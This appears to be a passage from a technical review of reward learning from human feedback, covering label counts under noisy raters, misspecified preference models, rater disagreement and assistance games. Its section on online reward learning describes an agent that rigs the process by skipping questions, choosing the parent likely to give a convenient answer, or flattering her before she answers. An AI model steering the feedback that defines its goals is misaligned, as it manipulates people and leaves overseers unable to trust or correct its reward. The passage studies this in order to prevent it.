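Even unlimited answers may leave the reward ambiguous if they all concern one environment. For example, people who watch a robot in a bungalow can't show it how much they mind noise on the stairs. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this, and they find that the remaining ambiguity differs greatly across 200 random layouts. In a further test with 50 larger gridworlds, a teacher who already knew the true reward chose the layouts and the feedback. The learned reward then led to perfect behaviour on ten new layouts, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did not. A small set of answers was therefore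 enough, but a learner that doesn't know the reward would still have to find the right questions.

### Counting labels

With teachers who make mistakes, the basic calculation is how many answers it takes to tell which of two options is better. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and the learner goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

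P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2n·(p − ½)²)

To bring this down to an error probability of δ, the learner needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2·(p − ½)²)

For a 5% error, the bound gives about 28 answers from a teacher who is right 73% of the time and about 2,400 from one who is right 52.5% of the time. The bound is conservative, and an exact calculation gives 11 and about 1,080 answers, respectively. At a minute per comparison, the exact numbers amount to 11 minutes and 18 hours for a single pair.

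Increasing confidence takes relatively few extra answers. For the better teacher, cutting the chance of error from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of answers needed under the Hoeffding bound from 28 to 50. Getting a thousand such pairs all right, with 95% confidence, takes 93 answers per pair. But halving a teacher's edge over chance quadruples the number of answers needed.

The formula also assumes independent answers. One person asked the same question 28 times will mostly repeat the first answer, even if it was a mistake. Asking 28 people avoids this, but they may want different things.

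### Very lopsided preferences

After 28 answers, the learner probably knows which option is better, but not by how much. If the true gap is 1 and β = 1, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.43. In general, for a large number of answers,

standard error of the gap ≈ 1 / (β·√(n·p·(1 − p)))

The two tasks, finding the better option and measuring the gap, are hard in opposite cases (again with β = 1):

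| True gap | Better option chosen | Answers to find the better option (5% error) | Answers to measure the gap (standard error 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 | 88,000 |

When one option nearly always wins, the learner can estimate the size of the gap only from the rare upsets. In each of the last three rows, it needs about four upsets, and these become exponentially rarer as the gap grows.

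A learner has trouble ranking good responses if it only compares each one with a weak opponent. Suppose response A has a reward 8 higher than the starting model's response, and response B has a reward 10 higher. The starting model's response beats A about once in 3,000 comparisons and B about once in 22,000, so the learner needs thousands of answers to tell A from B. A person who compares A and B directly picks B 88% of the time.

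Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that in all earlier guarantees for online RLHF, the number of comparisons grew exponentially with R, the range of the rewards. Their method compares the learner's answers with those of an opponent policy, which it periodically replaces with the policy learned so far. Each interval improves on the opponent by at least a constant amount while there is much left to gain, so about R intervals are enough. In their guarantee, the number of comparisons grows as R⁷.

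That rate is better in the limit, but it does not obviously give a smaller number in practice. Ignoring constants, R⁷ drops below e^R only when R passes about 21.5, where the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model and a reward model as the rater, the method had a win rate of 73.3% after three rounds, compared with 72.4% for a version without deliberate exploration.

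A separate test more directly supports the argument that a learner has little left to learn from an opponent it already beats in nearly every comparison. When Chen and colleagues kept the starting model as one side of every comparison, the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds. It kept shifting when both responses came from the latest policy.

### Good behaviour from fewer answers

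A robot choosing between two routes doesn't need to know the value of everything in the kitchen, so decision-focused acquisition rules can save queries. Two lines of work examine how few reward labels are enough to learn a good policy.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, let the agent explore first without any reward. The software then picks a batch of situations, and a person labels the action in each as good or bad. The true reward is always 0 or 1, and the person is right with probability greater than ½ + Δ. Ignoring logarithms, the number of questions is at most proportional to

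H·D² / Δ²

where H is the number of steps in an episode and D measures how complicated the reward function can be. A teacher who is right 52.5% of the time instead of 80% raises this limit by a factor of 144.

In the formula, the number of answers needed doesn't depend on how accurate the policy must be. In standard reinforcement learning, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many reward observations. Here it takes no additional answers, because a correct 0-or-1 label has no error left to reduce. Once the learner has classified everything, it can improve only by learning how the environment works, which takes more steps.

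This result depends on the clear line between good and bad, and on the person's answers following a pattern that the learner's model can represent. The proof also requires the learned reward to be right everywhere, so the method needs fewer labels because it skips some steps, not because it ignores parts of the reward that don't affect decisions. In a small simulation, learning a policy within 0.02 of the best took about 70 chosen questions or about 200 random ones. The software picks all the questions before the person answers any, so this is a fixed exploration budget with well-chosen questions and no adaptive timing.

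In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) leave parts of the reward unknown. They take recorded behaviour without rewards, reveal the rewards for a limited share of the states, set the rest of the rewards to zero, and train a policy on this data. The best choice of states led to near-optimal policies with far fewer labels than full labelling. Some of these states were on good paths, some were close enough that the agent might need to find its way back from them, and others were traps.

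Finding such states without knowing the rewards is harder, and no simple rule worked on every task. In a world of two rooms, labelling a random half of the states gave 70% of the maximum return, while favouring the most visited states gave 20%, probably because the recorded behaviour seldom reached the passage between the rooms. On a task with a cliff, labelling a random 30% of states gave an average return of −1,275, compared with −93 when the learner repeatedly labelled states that its current policy visited. The learner assumes that an unlabelled cliff has a reward of zero, so it treats the cliff as safe.

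Treating unknown states as zero also requires absolute rewards. If people give only comparisons, zero has no particular meaning, and the learner makes an assumption it can't check against their answers.

### Errors that more answers don't correct

All these counts assume that the learner has the right model of how people answer. Suppose people compare a table-clearing robot's results, where a spill is worse than a clean job by 10 and a slow job is worse than a quick one by 2. People follow the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1, except that they click at random 10% of the time, and the learner's model leaves out the random clicks.

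People then prefer the clean job to the spill 95% of the time, which the learner interprets as a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. They prefer the quick job to the slow one 84% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.7. The robot must now choose between working quickly, with a 30% chance of a spill, and working slowly, with none. The true expected loss is 3 for working quickly and 2 for working slowly, but the learner estimates 0.9 and 1.7. The robot therefore works quickly, and another million answers would only make the learner more certain of that choice.

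The answers can still reveal that the model is wrong. If A appears to beat B by 2.9, and B appears to beat C by the same amount, the model predicts that people will choose A over C 99.7% of the time. If they do so only 95% of the time, the designer should look for random clicks. The designer has to run this check because a learner that only updates its reward estimate does not test the rule it uses to interpret answers.

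An assistant can sometimes help a person without guessing what they want. In an example from Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, a robot can open doors for a person whose destination it doesn't know. It might wrongly infer that the person wants door B. If it instead tries to increase the number of places the person can reach, it opens B and C, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. This works when the assistant can keep several options open, but a robot that must choose between a quick job and a slow one can't do that.

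A reward model that is too simple to represent people's preferences causes a different error, and the choice of questions affects which mistake the learner makes. Suppose a person values plain tea at 0, tea with milk at 1, tea with lemon at 1 and tea with both at −5, because the milk curdles. The reward model has one weight for milk and one for lemon, and adds them. If the learner asks only about plain tea and tea with one addition, it learns a weight of 1 for each and serves tea with both, the worst option. If it asks about all six pairs of these teas equally often, the best fit is a weight of about −0.9 for each, and it serves plain tea. In either case, more answers would not lead it to serve tea with only milk or only lemon, the two options the person likes best.

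Disagreement between people sets another limit. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume an ideal rater and several imperfect sources of answers, whose choice probabilities each differ from the ideal rater's by a total of at most ω over the whole run. With K episodes and M sources, the best possible regret grows roughly as

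√(K/M) + ω

With 10,000 episodes and ω = 200, the average deviation is two percentage points. Ignoring constants, going from 4 sources to 100 lowers the first term from 50 to 10, but the total only from 250 to 210. If the average deviation stays at two points, ω keeps growing with the number of episodes, K, so the average loss per episode levels off instead of falling to zero. A learner that pools all the answers as if they came from the ideal rater can do far worse, with regret that grows as ω·√K until it reaches the order of K.

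When people want different things, there may be no ideal rater. Suppose seven of ten people in an office prefer an open window by 1 unit of reward, and three prefer it closed by 5. With β = 1 for everyone, a randomly chosen person picks "open" 51% of the time, so a reward model trained on pooled answers will score opening it higher. Yet the total utility is 15 for closing it and 7 for opening it. Adding utilities assumes that one person's unit of reward equals another's, which comparisons can't establish. Someone has to decide how to weigh the ten people's preferences before any number of answers can determine whether the window should be open.

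### An agent that influences the answers

The main safety argument for a separate learning phase is that an agent that acts while it learns its reward may steer the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer settles the child's reward function. In a gridworld version, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money if it is supposed to be a banker, 1 for reaching the stethoscope if it is supposed to be a doctor, and −0.1 for each step. Until it asks, it gives the two careers equal weight.

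For comparison, they take the mother's answer as correct. Depending on what the agent knows about the parents, it goes wrong in different ways:

- If both parents would say "doctor" and the agent knows it, it doesn't ask. It takes the money and expects 4.9, because half of the banker's reward still counts. Its true reward is −0.1.
- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to the mother to collect an answer it already knows. This costs four extra steps.
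- If the parents' answers are independent and equally likely to be either career, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 5.2 but gets 2.45 on average, while an agent that always asks the mother gets 5.0.

In the first two cases the learning process is riggable, meaning the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects to learn. In the third, neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", so the agent can't change the expected result, but it can still pick the wrong source. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, under which a process is uninfluenceable if the answers only reveal a reward function that facts about the environment have already fixed.

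A fixed questioning phase can prevent all three failures. If the designer decides that the mother will answer one question on the first day, the agent can't avoid the question, repeat it or ask somebody else instead. This works only if the agent ignores its later reward when choosing actions during the phase. Otherwise, an agent that could flatter the mother before she answered would have a reason to do so.

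But adaptive querying doesn't have to create this incentive. If the learner that gives equal probability to apples and bananas being better asks a teacher with β = 1, its probability for apples will become 0.73 or 0.27 with equal chances, so the average stays at 0.5. A Bayesian learner can't expect a question to move its beliefs in a chosen direction if it uses the same model to predict answers and to learn from them. The agent in the gridworld violates this condition because it knows what its parents will say but doesn't learn from the answer until it hears it.

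Armstrong and colleagues propose repairing any learning process by having the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default behaviour, such as walking straight to the mother. Its actual behaviour then doesn't affect which reward function is correct. But the designer has to define "asking" and "mother" precisely in advance, and a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Preventing the agent from steering the process therefore limits people's ability to correct the first reward function if it turns out to be wrong.

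### Asking when the question becomes relevant

The opposing argument comes from assistance games, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant doesn't know at first (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, *AssistanceZero*, 2025). Learning and acting are parts of a single problem, so the assistant can act on what it knows, watch what the person does, and ask when an answer would change its next step. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is better than learning the reward function before acting, because many questions become relevant only later.

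Waiting to ask about a situation until it arises can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose a household robot could face 100 kinds of situation that each call for a different judgment, and each has a 5% chance of ever arising. If each judgment takes 11 answers, settling all of them in advance takes 1,100 answers, while waiting takes 55 on average.

Waiting to ask is also risky, because the person may be asleep when the pan catches fire. If asking in advance reduces the reward by 1, being caught without an answer reduces it by 100, and the situation has a 2% chance of arising, then the expected loss from waiting is 2, so the robot should ask now. An assistant that plans ahead can make this calculation for each question, whereas a fixed exploration phase treats all questions alike.

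Such an assistant is difficult to build. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it needs an accurate model of how people behave and a way to plan under uncertainty in complex environments. An assistant with a wrong model of people can become confident in the wrong reward and stop asking, like the table-clearing robot that underestimated spills. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

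The argument about steering concerns how answers determine the reward function, and the argument about relevance concerns when to ask. A designer can decide before deployment whose answers count and how to interpret them, and still let the robot choose when to ask. The mother's answer can be final whether the robot asks her on the first day or on the day it first has to choose between the money and the stethoscope, as long as the robot can't gain by delaying the question or by changing what she would say.
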